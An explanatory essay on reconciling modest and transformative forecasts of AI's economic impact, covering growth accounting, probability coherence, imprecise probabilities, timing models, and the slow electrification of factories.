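# Expecting both modest and transformative effects from AI under uncertainty about timing and size

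## What is being forecast, and what "modest" and "transformative" mean

Economists, researchers and investors have made widely differing forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect output, jobs and daily life. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) contrasts economists' papers, in which AI makes output 4 percent higher by 2040, with the views of AI researchers and chief executives, who expect a large effect on growth within decades or even years. Some people hold a version of both views, though most discussion treats them as belonging to rival camps.

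An economist might forecast in October 2026 that the US economy will still be growing at about 2 percent a year in 2030, with unemployment in its usual range, and also call AI the most important technology anyone has ever made. Whether these statements contradict each other depends on which effect each one refers to, by what date, in what statistic and with what probability.

Several writers come close to this position. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) says AI is likely the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it distinctly possible that growth will speed up, but he expects bottlenecks to delay the large gains. The managing editor of the journal that published his essay concludes in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) that the effect on total growth will be modest for at least that long. Outside economics,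 the Substack writer oliviahelens largely grants in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the labour market of 2035 will still be recognisable, but she thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

A modest expectation is that AI will leave growth, employment and similar aggregates within their recent historical range over a stated period. A transformative expectation is that AI will cause a change at least as large as the industrial revolution, whether or not it shows up early in statistics. The combined view consists of both expectations.

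### Capability, diffusion and effect

A forecast of impact covers what AI systems can do (capability), how widely people and firms use them (diffusion), and what follows from that use (effect). Suppose a laboratory builds a system that can prepare a company's accounts without help (capability), and most firms come to rely on it (diffusion). The effects could include cheaper accounts, fewer junior accountants and perhaps new kinds of fraud. Each step can happen years after the one before, or not at all.

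Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use almost the same division in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers. They point out that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first appear, while economists forecast measurable change in the economy. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. If one person predicts AGI by 2030 and another predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, both can be right.

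Forecasts also depend heavily on the wording of the target. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor." The two dates are 69 years apart, though a reader could take both phrases to mean "when AI can do our jobs."

Narayanan's slide deck *AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of innovations into finer stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, early adopters try the products, and people and organisations adapt to them only after that. He describes a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful.

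It is unclear how long these gaps last. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the sector first adopted electricity. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure measures diffusion, though, so it doesn't distinguish a person who asks for a recipe from a firm that has rebuilt its billing department.

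Some effects need hardly any diffusion. If one criminal group gains access to an AI system that can break into banks, it can do damage before other firms in the economy adopt AI.

### Level effects and growth effects

Economists usually look for AI's effects in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. If GDP goes from $100 billion to $102 billion after inflation, the economy has grown by 2 percent. Part of that growth comes from people working more hours and part from firms adding machines and buildings. The rest is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, defines as output per unit of all inputs.

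Suppose GDP grows by 2.5 percent, hours worked by 0.6 percent and capital by 3 percent. With a weight of two thirds on labour and one third on capital, roughly their shares of income, labour contributes 0.4 points of growth and capital 1.0. The remaining 1.1 points are TFP growth. The split matters for AI because a data-centre boom can raise GDP growth through investment without raising TFP. Two forecasters who disagree about AI's effect on growth may therefore be using different measures.

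A higher level of output also differs from a higher rate of growth. A level effect makes the economy larger once, after which it grows at its old pace, while a growth effect raises the pace, so output moves further and further above its old path. Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the inputs to the economy, and GDP rises by 19 percent. The table compares this level effect with a lasting rise in growth from 2 to 3 percent, starting from output of 100 and assuming that the 19 percent arrives evenly over the first twenty years.

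| Years from now | Growth of 2% throughout | Growth of 2%, plus a one-time gain of 19% | Growth of 3% throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 149 | 177 | 181 |
| 50 | 269 | 320 | 438 |
| 100 | 724 | 862 | 1,922 |

After twenty years the two kinds of effect are nearly the same size. Growth runs at about 2.9 percent while the one-time gain is arriving, and a statistician in year 15 would have great trouble telling which column the economy was in. After a century one economy is more than twice as large as the other. A forecast that stops in 2030 or 2040 therefore leaves most of the question of transformative effects open.

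### What counts as transformative

Holden Karnofsky wrote the most influential definition of transformative AI in 2016 for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often use a measurable version, either a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour.

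The same future can be transformative by one of these measures and not by the other. In Jones's calculation, AI takes over *all* cognitive labour, which easily meets the automation test, but the economy makes only a one-time gain of 19 percent. A tenfold acceleration from 2 percent would mean growth of 20 percent every year. Calling AI transformative because it meets the automation test is therefore not a claim about growth.

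"Explosive growth" is a narrower term for growth many times faster than the recent norm. Writers often put it at about 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the recent pace of the world economy. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2 percent growth and in under three years at 30 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, and objects that the fastest scenario in a paper by Jones reaches only 13 percent by then. Growth of 13 percent would be more than six times the American norm but still short of the usual threshold for explosive growth. The term is also used loosely. In slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones writes that growth could "explode — but slowly".

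Electricity shows how a technology can be transformative in one sense and modest in another. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and fifty years later electrification had remade factories and city life. Yet American income per person grew at about 2 percent a year on average before, during and after this change, although Jones allows that growth might have slowed without inventions of this kind. Someone in 1880 could have correctly predicted both that electric power would change how nearly everyone lived and that the long-run growth rate would stay about the same.

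The word "transformative" does not cleanly separate the camps. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue against visions of AI as a superintelligent species of its own, yet they class electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal". Expecting transformative effects is compatible with expecting modest ones if "transformative" means a change like electricity, but it contradicts a forecast of 2 percent growth in 2035 if the word means tenfold growth by 2035.

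### Medians, means and conditions

Much of the remaining confusion comes from how people summarise uncertainty. A forecaster might think of a hundred equally likely futures and write down the growth rate for 2040 in each. Growth is 2 percent in 85 of them, 4 percent in 10, and 30 percent in 5.

The median is the middle value when the futures are ranked from lowest to highest growth, here 2 percent. The mean, or average, is 3.6 percent because the five explosive futures raise it, though no single future has growth of 3.6 percent. A percentile marks a position in the same ranking. The 90th percentile is 4 percent, since at least 90 of the futures have growth of 4 percent or less, and the 98th is 30 percent. The headlines "forecaster expects 2 percent", "forecaster expects 3.6 percent" and "forecaster sees a chance of 30 percent" could all describe the same set of beliefs.

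All of these figures are unconditional forecasts, which use every future, weighted by its probability. A conditional forecast uses only the futures in which a stated scenario happens. If AI automates most research in exactly the five explosive futures, then the forecast conditional on that automation is 30 percent. A forecaster can give that answer without thinking the scenario is likely.

### Four readings of the combined view

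There are at least four ways to expect both modest and transformative effects from AI, and a person may combine them.

- The effects are small soon and large later. Growth stays near 2 percent through the 2030s, and AI multiplies it in the second half of the century.
- The effects are small in most scenarios and large in a few. The forecaster gives ordinary growth in 2040 a 95 percent chance and explosive growth in the same year a 5 percent chance.
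- The effects are large but missing from the statistics. Free medical advice from AI adds healthy years to millions of lives, and GDP hardly moves because nobody pays for the advice.
- The effects are large but hidden until late. AI systems slowly become able to disable power grids, and nothing outside the laboratories looks different until someone uses the ability.

The paper that Coey discusses, by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, is a clear case of "small soon, large later", since the growth explosion it describes might not be detectable until some time after 2100. The February slides instead present two scenarios: AI accelerates growth, or "business as usual" continues and AI only keeps growth at 2 percent for a while longer. Jones also gives a reason to take hidden consequences seriously. Bottlenecks slow the benefits of AI, but a system that fails when any one part fails is easy to damage,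 and he worries that someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

Not everyone can use all four ways of reconciling a modest forecast with a transformative one. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides people who believe in a transformation into a "strong" group, who think it inevitable, and a "weak" group, who think it likely but uncertain. A strong believer cannot say that the effects are large in only a few scenarios. To forecast modest growth as well, they have to point to dates, gaps in the statistics, or consequences that haven't appeared yet.

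Amara's law is a familiar slogan for the idea that effects are small at first and large later. It holds that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. Roy Amara was an engineer and longtime president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. He probably did say it, since a colleague at the institute quoted it as his in an obituary, Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008). The date is much less clear. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) gives 1978 without a source, whereas Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, reports that colleagues suggest some time in the 1960s or 1970s.

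The idea is probably older than Amara's version. J.C.R. Licklider wrote in a 1965 book, which Futility Closet also quotes, that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. He already called this a "modern maxim". Bill Gates used two years and ten years in 1996, according to the quotation collection WIST (2023). The numbers vary because they aren't based on data. Amara's wording doesn't define the length of the short run, so it is compatible with almost any delay.

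The maxim does have a plausible mechanism. The column reproduced in Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes early disappointment to friction (procurement, compatibility checks, training, staff who like their routines) and late surprise to the accumulation of many small changes that no single firm planned. Its example is digital music. The MP3 format solved the technical problem, but the industry then spent years in legal conflict with falling revenue, and a reasonable observer might have written the technology off. Two decades later, streaming had changed how people make, sell and hear music. But this example comes from the technologies that eventually succeeded, and the maxim offers no way to tell in advance which early disappointments will do so.

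The usual reference for effects that the statistics miss is a sentence by the economist Robert Solow: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote* traces it to page 36 of the New York Times Book Review of July 12, 1987, and notes that many people wrongly credit the New York Review of Books. Solow was reviewing *Manufacturing Matters*, a book by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman on the decline of American industry.

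Solow (1987), in *We'd Better Watch Out*, was teasing two authors who claimed a technological revolution but declined to show that it had raised productivity. He had just observed that what everyone felt to be a revolution had come with a slowdown in productivity growth everywhere, including Japan. His sentence is often taken to mean that the gains were real and the statisticians had missed them, but he doesn't suggest this anywhere in the review. The slowdown was large. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* gives growth in American output per hour as 3.4 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.2 percent from 1979 to 1997. The same article adds that economists have long thought output in service industries is poorly measured, and the reading of Solow's joke as a claim about invisible benefits comes from that argument, not from Solow.

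Solow later revised the remark. A reader's comment under the Stand-Up Economist post quotes him telling the New York Times in 2000 that computers could now be seen in the productivity statistics. By his account, the effects of computers seem more likely to have come late than to have gone unmeasured.

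## When the two expectations are consistent in probability

Some people expect AI to have small effects in most scenarios and large effects in a few. Whether they contradict themselves depends partly on what they mean by "expect", which can refer to the most likely outcome, the median or the mean. For example, if a forecaster gives growth in 2040 a 40 percent chance of being 2 percent, a 35 percent chance of being 4 percent and a 25 percent chance of being 20 percent, her most likely outcome is 2 percent, her median is 4 percent and her mean is 7.2 percent.

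### A small median with a large mean

A simpler forecast, also invented, has an 85 percent chance of 2 percent growth and a 15 percent chance of 20 percent growth. The median and the likeliest outcome are both 2 percent, and the mean is:

0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 1.7 + 3.0 = 4.7 percent

If the faster rate were 40 percent instead of 20, the mean would rise to 7.7 percent and the median would stay at 2.

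The best single number to report depends on how errors harm the person using the forecast. If the harm is proportional to the size of the error, the median does better: a forecast of 2 percent is off by 2.7 points on average, and a forecast of 4.7 percent is off by 4.6. If the harm grows with the square of the error, so that one huge error is worse than many small ones, the mean does better, with an average squared error of 41 against 49. An economist who wants to be close most of the time should therefore report 2 percent, even if she gives explosive growth a 15 percent chance.

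The mean growth rate still understates how much the unlikely scenario matters for average output, because growth compounds. If each rate lasts for ten years and output starts at 100, output reaches 122 in the ordinary case and 619 in the fast one, for an average of about 197. Steady growth at the mean rate of 4.7 percent would bring it only to 158. The fast scenario accounts for 47 percent of average output after ten years and 82 percent after twenty. If extra income matters less to people who are already rich, the fast scenario should count for less in average welfare than these output shares suggest.

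### How scenario forecasts combine

Once a person has given every scenario a probability and a conditional forecast, the laws of probability determine the overall forecast. Let R be the event that AI automates most research by 2035, and let A be the event that growth exceeds 10 percent in 2040. The law of total probability states:

P(A) = P(R) × P(A given R) + P(not R) × P(A given not R)

Suppose a forecaster gives R a 15 percent chance, and gives A a 60 percent chance if R happens and a 1 percent chance if it doesn't. Then P(A) is 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.01, or just under 10 percent. If he also says that the overall chance of such growth is 2 percent, he has contradicted himself, because the scenario in which AI automates research (R) already contributes 9 percent.

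Repeating this calculation for every possible growth rate gives the mixture distribution. If F(x) is the probability that growth is x or less, and the scenarios have probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, then:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + …

A mixture distribution can have two humps, one around ordinary growth and a smaller one around much faster growth, and the usual summaries may miss the smaller one. Surveys often ask for a 10th and a 90th percentile. Someone who gives explosive growth a 9 percent chance can correctly report a 90th percentile of 3 percent growth, because the explosive outcomes all lie above that percentile. Someone who gives it a 15 percent chance can't, because her 90th percentile falls among the explosive outcomes. A forecaster who reports a narrow range may therefore still give transformation a chance of up to 10 percent.

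### Why incoherence is a fault

The standard argument for obeying the laws of probability is the Dutch book argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces to a 1926 remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The argument treats a person's degree of belief in a statement as a price. If she is 30 percent confident, she should be willing to buy or sell for 30 cents a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true.

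Suppose an economist tells a central bank that there is a 95 percent chance that growth in 2040 will be below 10 percent. That evening, at a conference on AI, he gives growth of 10 percent or more a 15 percent chance. By his own estimates, he should be willing to pay 95 cents for a bet that pays $1 if growth is below 10 percent, and 15 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it isn't. If a bookmaker sells him both, he spends $1.10 and gets back $1, because exactly one of the bets will pay. He loses 10 cents whatever growth turns out to be.

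The theorem behind the argument covers every violation of the basic axioms, which require that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, that a logical truth has probability 1, and that the probabilities of incompatible statements add up. Anyone whose prices violate one of these axioms can be offered a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955, showing that prices that satisfy the axioms can't lead to a sure loss, given suitable limits on the bets. The law of total probability follows from the addition axiom and the definition of conditional probability, so the argument also applies to scenario forecasts.

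The obvious objection is that the economist can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, even if his forecasts are inconsistent. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that the same prices could make the economist money. If he sells both bets for a total of $1.10, he pays out only $1, a sure gain that Hájek calls a "Czech Book". If the possibility of a sure loss counts against incoherence, the possibility of a sure gain seems to count in its favour. Hájek's proposed repair is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones.

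Ramsey's remarks suggest a different reply. He wrote that the choices of someone who broke these laws would depend on the form in which the options were offered. The economist values a certain dollar at $1.10 when it is offered as two bets and at $1 when it is offered as a dollar. His valuations are inconsistent whether or not he bets, and the loss is only a vivid illustration of this.

This version still assumes that degrees of belief determine how people value bets and that the values of separate bets add up. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but reasonably refuse to take both. According to the encyclopedia, the argument establishes a defect in how an incoherent person evaluates options, but only under idealised assumptions, and it leaves open whether every incoherent belief is irrational.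 The weaker conclusion seems to be enough for economic forecasts, because people use them to make decisions. A finance ministry that used the 95 percent in its budget and the 15 percent in its AI strategy would be basing its plans on probabilities that total 110 percent for outcomes that can't both happen.

### A test using variance

Forecasts can also conflict in ways that are harder to see. Variance measures how spread out a distribution is: it is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The law of total variance splits the overall variance into the spread within each scenario and the spread between the scenarios' means:

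σ² = Σ wₛσₛ² + Σ wₛ(μₛ − μ)²

Here wₛ is the probability of scenario s, μₛ and σₛ are its mean and standard deviation, and μ and σ are the overall mean and standard deviation. A person's beliefs about the rapid scenario and the overall distribution determine what she must believe about the remaining scenarios. The table shows this calculation for two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, with growth in percent a year.

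| Step | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the rapid scenario | 10% | 30% |
| Mean and standard deviation in that scenario | 5 and 2 | 5 and 1.5 |
| Overall mean and standard deviation | 2.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 and 1 |
| Mean of the remaining scenarios | (2.5 − 0.1 × 5) / 0.9 = 2.22 | (2.5 − 0.3 × 5) / 0.7 = 1.43 |
| Overall variance | 1.5² = 2.25 | 1² = 1 |
| Part from spread within the rapid scenario | 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 | 0.3 × 1.5² = 0.675 |
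| Part from distance between the means | 0.1 × (5 − 2.5)² + 0.9 × (2.22 − 2.5)² = 0.694 | 0.3 × (5 − 2.5)² + 0.7 × (1.43 − 2.5)² = 2.679 |
| Part left for the remaining scenarios | 2.25 − 0.4 − 0.694 = 1.156 | 1 − 0.675 − 2.679 = −2.354 |
| Variance of the remaining scenarios | 1.156 / 0.9 = 1.28 | −2.354 / 0.7 = −3.36 |
| Standard deviation of the remaining scenarios | 1.13 | Impossible |

Ana's numbers are consistent. If the rapid scenario doesn't happen, she must expect growth of about 2.2 percent, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is an ordinary forecast. No distribution matches Ben's numbers. The distance between his scenario means alone produces more than twice the variance he allows overall, so the remaining scenarios would need a negative variance, which is impossible because variance is an average of squares.

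Ben could make his forecast consistent by raising his overall standard deviation to at least 1.83, cutting the probability of the rapid scenario to about 10.8 percent, or lowering mean growth in that scenario to just under 3.4 percent. His current overall forecast is about as narrow as one that ignores AI, so it doesn't seem to account for the 30 percent probability he gives the rapid scenario.

The test is hard to apply in practice because forecasters usually state percentiles and rarely standard deviations. For a bell curve, the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles is about 2.6 standard deviations, so an analyst might use that ratio to estimate the standard deviation. But if a forecaster gives 20 percent growth a 9 percent chance and otherwise expects 2 percent, her 10th and 90th percentiles are both 2 percent. The estimated standard deviation would be zero, when the true figure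 is 5.2 percentage points, and the test would wrongly indicate a contradiction.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used simpler checks in a survey that asked for growth forecasts both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They flagged anyone whose overall forecast was outside the range of their scenario forecasts, a rule that is sound for medians as well as means. They also flagged overall forecasts that differed from the probability-weighted average of the scenario forecasts by more than five times the overall forecast.

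That second tolerance is very wide, since someone who forecast 2 percent overall could pass with scenario forecasts averaging 12 percent. But some tolerance is necessary because the checks used medians, which don't average the way means do. In the example with probabilities of 85 and 15 percent, the weighted average of the scenario medians is 4.7 percent and the true median is 2 percent, even though the forecasts are consistent. If Ben's means were also his medians, he would pass both checks, and his inconsistency would show only in his spread.

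### Whether 85 percent is enough for belief

Someone who gives transformation a 15 percent chance might want to say simply that she believes AI will be ordinary. Philosophers distinguish degrees of belief, which can take any value from 0 to 100 percent, from outright belief, which a person either has or lacks. The Lockean thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* defines it, says that a person should believe a statement if and only if her degree of belief in it is above a certain threshold. Her degree of belief that AI will be ordinary is 85 percent, so she should believe it if the threshold is 80 percent but not if it is 90 percent. Under a rival rule, she should believe whatever she thinks is more likely true than false, which includes the claim that AI will be ordinary.

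People talk this way all the time, which is a reason to let her say it. Commuters believe that their train will come, though they know that some trains don't. On this view, outright belief is a convenient label for high confidence, and she can go back to the 15 percent whenever a decision depends on it.

The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961, shows a problem with believing every claim whose probability passes a threshold. Suppose a forecaster sees nine ways in which AI could transform the world, at most one of which can happen, and gives each a 10 percent chance. With a threshold of 85 percent, he believes of each one that it won't happen. He also believes that one of the nine will happen, since their chances add up to 90 percent. These ten beliefs can't all be true. If he can also combine his beliefs, he ends up believing that none of the nine will happen, to which he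 gives only a 10 percent chance. Real forecasters could make this mistake by dismissing transformative scenarios one at a time.

Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* lists the lottery paradox among the problems for the thesis, along with the preface paradox and the problem of merely statistical evidence. In the preface paradox, an author believes every sentence in her book but also reasonably believes that the book contains a mistake. Defenders of the Lockean thesis can argue that if careful authors hold such beliefs, then perhaps people shouldn't assume that they may believe a long conjunction just because they believe each part of it.

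The case against letting her say outright that AI will be ordinary is stronger when her evidence is merely statistical. Suppose that 85 of the 100 people at a concert got in without paying, and nothing else is known about any of them. Most people wouldn't say outright that a particular member of the audience got in without paying, though they would put the probability at 85 percent. Part of the argument for ordinary growth is similar. American growth stayed near 2 percent through electrification and computing, so it will probably stay there with AI. On this view, she may say that AI will *probably* be ordinary, but must leave open whether it will be.

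The two sides agree about the probability and would accept the same bets, so they mostly disagree about what the word "believe" commits a speaker to. The stricter usage seems better for forecasts. A listener who hears "I believe AI will be ordinary" can't tell whether the speaker thinks the probability is 85 percent or 99 percent, and average output after twenty years depends heavily on that difference. Neither usage allows a speaker to believe outright both that AI will be ordinary and that it will be transformative, by the same date and the same measure. She can believe at most one of these and take the other seriously as a possibility.

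### When no single probability seems justified

The 15 percent may seem arbitrary. There is no record of past AI transformations to count, and a forecaster who writes 15 percent might struggle to explain why she didn't write 8 or 25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) raises the same doubt about the chance that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. If 0.75 seems right, why not 0.7497? John Maynard Keynes had already denied in 1921 that every probability has a numerical value, according to the entry's *Historical appendix*.

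Theories of imprecise probability replace a single probability with a set of them. The set can be pictured as a committee of imaginary forecasters, each with precise, coherent probabilities that are compatible with the evidence. The real forecaster commits herself only to what all of them accept. Suppose the members' probabilities of transformation range from 2 to 30 percent, and growth will again be either 2 percent without transformation or 20 percent with it. Mean growth then ranges from 2.4 to 7.4 percent across the members, but median growth is 2 percent for all of them. The forecaster can therefore hold firmly that median growth is modest without having a settled view of the mean.

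She can also decline to take either side of a bet. Suppose a bet that pays $1 if transformation occurs costs 15 cents. Some committee members would buy it and others would sell it, so she may do neither. A person with one precise probability always finds at least one side of such a bet acceptable.

Supporters of imprecise probabilities argue that a single number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses gives heads 50 percent on the next toss, and so may someone who knows nothing about the coin. Similarly, a 15 percent chance of rain based on decades of weather records looks the same as a 15 percent chance of transformation based on a hunch. Those who prefer precise probabilities reply that the difference appears in how people respond to new evidence. One more toss hardly changes the well-informed person's estimate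 but changes the other person's a lot. This reply accounts for the difference in evidence, but it doesn't justify many people's preference for betting on the familiar coin.

Critics object that imprecise probabilities permit too many choices. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of losses if transformation comes. It is worth the money if the probability of transformation is above 10 percent, so the committee, whose probabilities range from 2 to 30 percent, is divided. Under a rule associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, a person may choose any option that at least one member ranks best. She may therefore fund the programme or refuse it, and her beliefs don't help her decide which to do.

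Adam Elga pressed the objection further in 2010 with a pair of bets. In an AI version, bet A loses $10 if transformation comes and wins $15 if it doesn't, while bet B wins $15 if transformation comes and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both bets guarantees a $5 gain. When a committee's probabilities run from 20 to 80 percent, a member at 80 percent would refuse A and a member at 20 percent would refuse B. If one member's support is enough to justify refusing a bet, the forecaster may turn down both and give up the $5, though no single member would refuse both.

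Elga concluded that rational people need precise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jake Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, found that some decision rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets, and that Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that allow refusing both, and point out that the stricter rule has odd consequences in other problems. So Elga's example counts against particular decision rules more than against imprecise beliefs.

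A set that is too wide also prevents learning, because an imprecise forecast has to exclude some probabilities to respond to evidence. Suppose that new evidence is twice as likely if transformation is coming as if it isn't. The range of 2 to 30 percent then becomes roughly 4 to 46 percent. But a forecaster who says that nobody can possibly know, and so starts with a range of 0 to 100 percent, still has that range after seeing the evidence, and no amount of further evidence of this kind will narrow it.

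### Coherent forecasts can still be wrong

A person's forecasts can be coherent, meaning consistent with one another, without being accurate. One forecaster can give explosive growth a 0.1 percent chance and another a 90 percent chance, and both can pass every test above. In the earlier example, changing the 15 percent to 1.5 percent lowers the mean from 4.7 to about 2.3 percent, and the forecasts are still coherent.

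Coherence also doesn't help a forecaster who starts out certain. If she gives a scenario a probability of exactly zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever she observes. And an incoherent forecaster can be more accurate than a coherent one. If growth in 2040 is 6 percent, Ben's incoherent probabilities will have been more accurate than those of a coherent colleague who ruled out anything above 3 percent.

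## Small effects soon and large effects later

A forecast of 2 percent growth in 2030 is consistent with a forecast of a transformed economy in 2060. The simplest reason to make both forecasts is uncertainty about when the transformation will begin.

### Uncertainty about dates alone

Suppose a forecaster thinks that in each year there is a 4 percent chance that an AI transformation begins, if it hasn't begun already. The chance that it begins within n years is:

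1 − 0.96ⁿ

The cumulative probability is 18 percent within 5 years and 64 percent within 25, and the median is year 17. If she forecasts in October 2026, she should expect 2031 to be ordinary and the transformative effects to have arrived by 2051.

If growth is 2 percent until the transformation begins and 20 percent from then on, her median growth forecast is 2 percent for late 2040 and 20 percent for late 2046. The median jumps because the cumulative chance that the transformation has begun passes one half in the early 2040s. She doesn't have a particular event in mind for those years.

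Other summaries of the same belief give very different dates. The most likely year for the transformation to begin is the first, at 4 percent. The chance that it begins in the second year is slightly lower, at 3.84 percent (0.96 × 4), because that can happen only if it didn't begin in the first. But the average wait is 25 years.

With a constant yearly chance, quiet years also don't bring the median any closer. If nothing has happened by 2031, the median is still 17 years away. According to research that Sarma and colleagues cite, forecasters have tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead whenever asked, though the dataset is small. People who correctly believed in a constant 4 percent yearly chance would have produced the same pattern, so it doesn't by itself show that the forecasts are worthless.

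A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance of a transformation has to lower her estimate as years pass without one. If she gives equal weight to yearly chances of 1 percent and 7 percent, ten such years should lower her estimate from 4 percent to about 3.1 percent.

The yearly chance might also change over time. The table compares the constant chance with one that starts at 1 percent and rises by a percentage point each year, and with one that starts at 8 percent and shrinks by a tenth of its value each year.

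| Chance that transformation begins | Constant 4% | Rising from 1% | Falling from 8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within 5 years | 18% | 14% | 29% |
| Within 10 years | 34% | 43% | 42% |
| Within 25 years | 64% | 97% | 53% |
| Median | Year 17 | Year 12 | Year 18 |

The rising chance fits the view that each year of research brings the threshold closer. It sharpens the contrast between the short and the long run, because it makes the transformation less likely in the next five years but almost certain within twenty-five. The falling chance fits the view that today's rapid growth in spending on computing power is AI's best opportunity and can't last. Its median is only a year later than the constant chance's, but it makes the transformation much more likely in the next five years and leaves a 44 percent chance that it never comes.

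### How long factories took to use electricity

The usual explanation for why large effects should come late is slow diffusion, with the electrification of factories as the usual example. Uncertainty about dates doesn't explain the delay.

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to an article at History News Network. The economic historian David (1990), in a paper comparing dynamos with computers, reports that electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of American factories' mechanical drive in 1899, and that only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, puts electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing at 10 percent in 1900 and 80 percent in 1930.

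In old steam-powered factories, a single large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the production line on several floors around the engine. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (fasterplease) explains that they at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and kept everything else. The larger gains needed a separate motor on each machine, which factories began to adopt in the 1920s. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) finds that this saved energy, but that the more important benefit was greater output from the same capital and labour.

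David attributes the delay largely to cost. A factory owner with a working steam plant would have had to scrap it to get the full benefit of electricity, and this often didn't pay until the plant wore out. Owners could therefore have fully understood the new technology and still waited to adopt it.

Slow adoption also limits the effect on national statistics. Suppose that electrification makes a factory 30 percent more productive. If factories that produce 5 percent of an industry's output adopt it, the industry's productivity rises by 1.5 percent, and at 50 percent adoption it rises by 15 percent. Similarly, according to an IMF article (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam in Britain's industrial revolution came only after 1830, because the sectors that used it were at first too small to matter much.

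Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, find that electricity raised labour productivity quickly, and that organisational changes soon followed. They present this as a challenge to the established account, so it is odd that Sarma and colleagues cite the paper in support of a lag of two to four decades. The findings may still be compatible, because Fiszbein and colleagues study particular industries in particular counties. Gains could have come quickly wherever electricity arrived, even if it spread slowly across the country. If so, the history is much better evidence for slow adoption than for a long delay between adoption and benefits. A firm that adopts AI might see gains within a year or two, though some of its spending on reorganisation may not appear in the statistics as investment.

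### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, and they call this the median outcome. Their forecast therefore allows for faster change, but they give no probabilities.

They argue that AI has effects only when people use it, and that progress towards that use has a speed limit at every stage. The table is based on slides in which Narayanan lists, for each stage, an example, some of the limits and a way to measure progress.

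| Stage | Example | What limits the speed | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowding into the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | An AI code editor | The last steps of development; unreliable performance | Studies of how much a product helps its users |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Time to learn; safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms | Economic indicators |

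Self-driving cars show how one stage can hold back another. Developers need the cars on real roads to find unusual situations, but they can't put many there until the cars handle such situations safely. Narayanan thinks much of AI now faces this problem because it has already learned what it can from the internet and must learn the rest through use. Medicine has a related difficulty. According to an article in Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor studied AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis, and these tools often failed when hospitals tried them on real patients.

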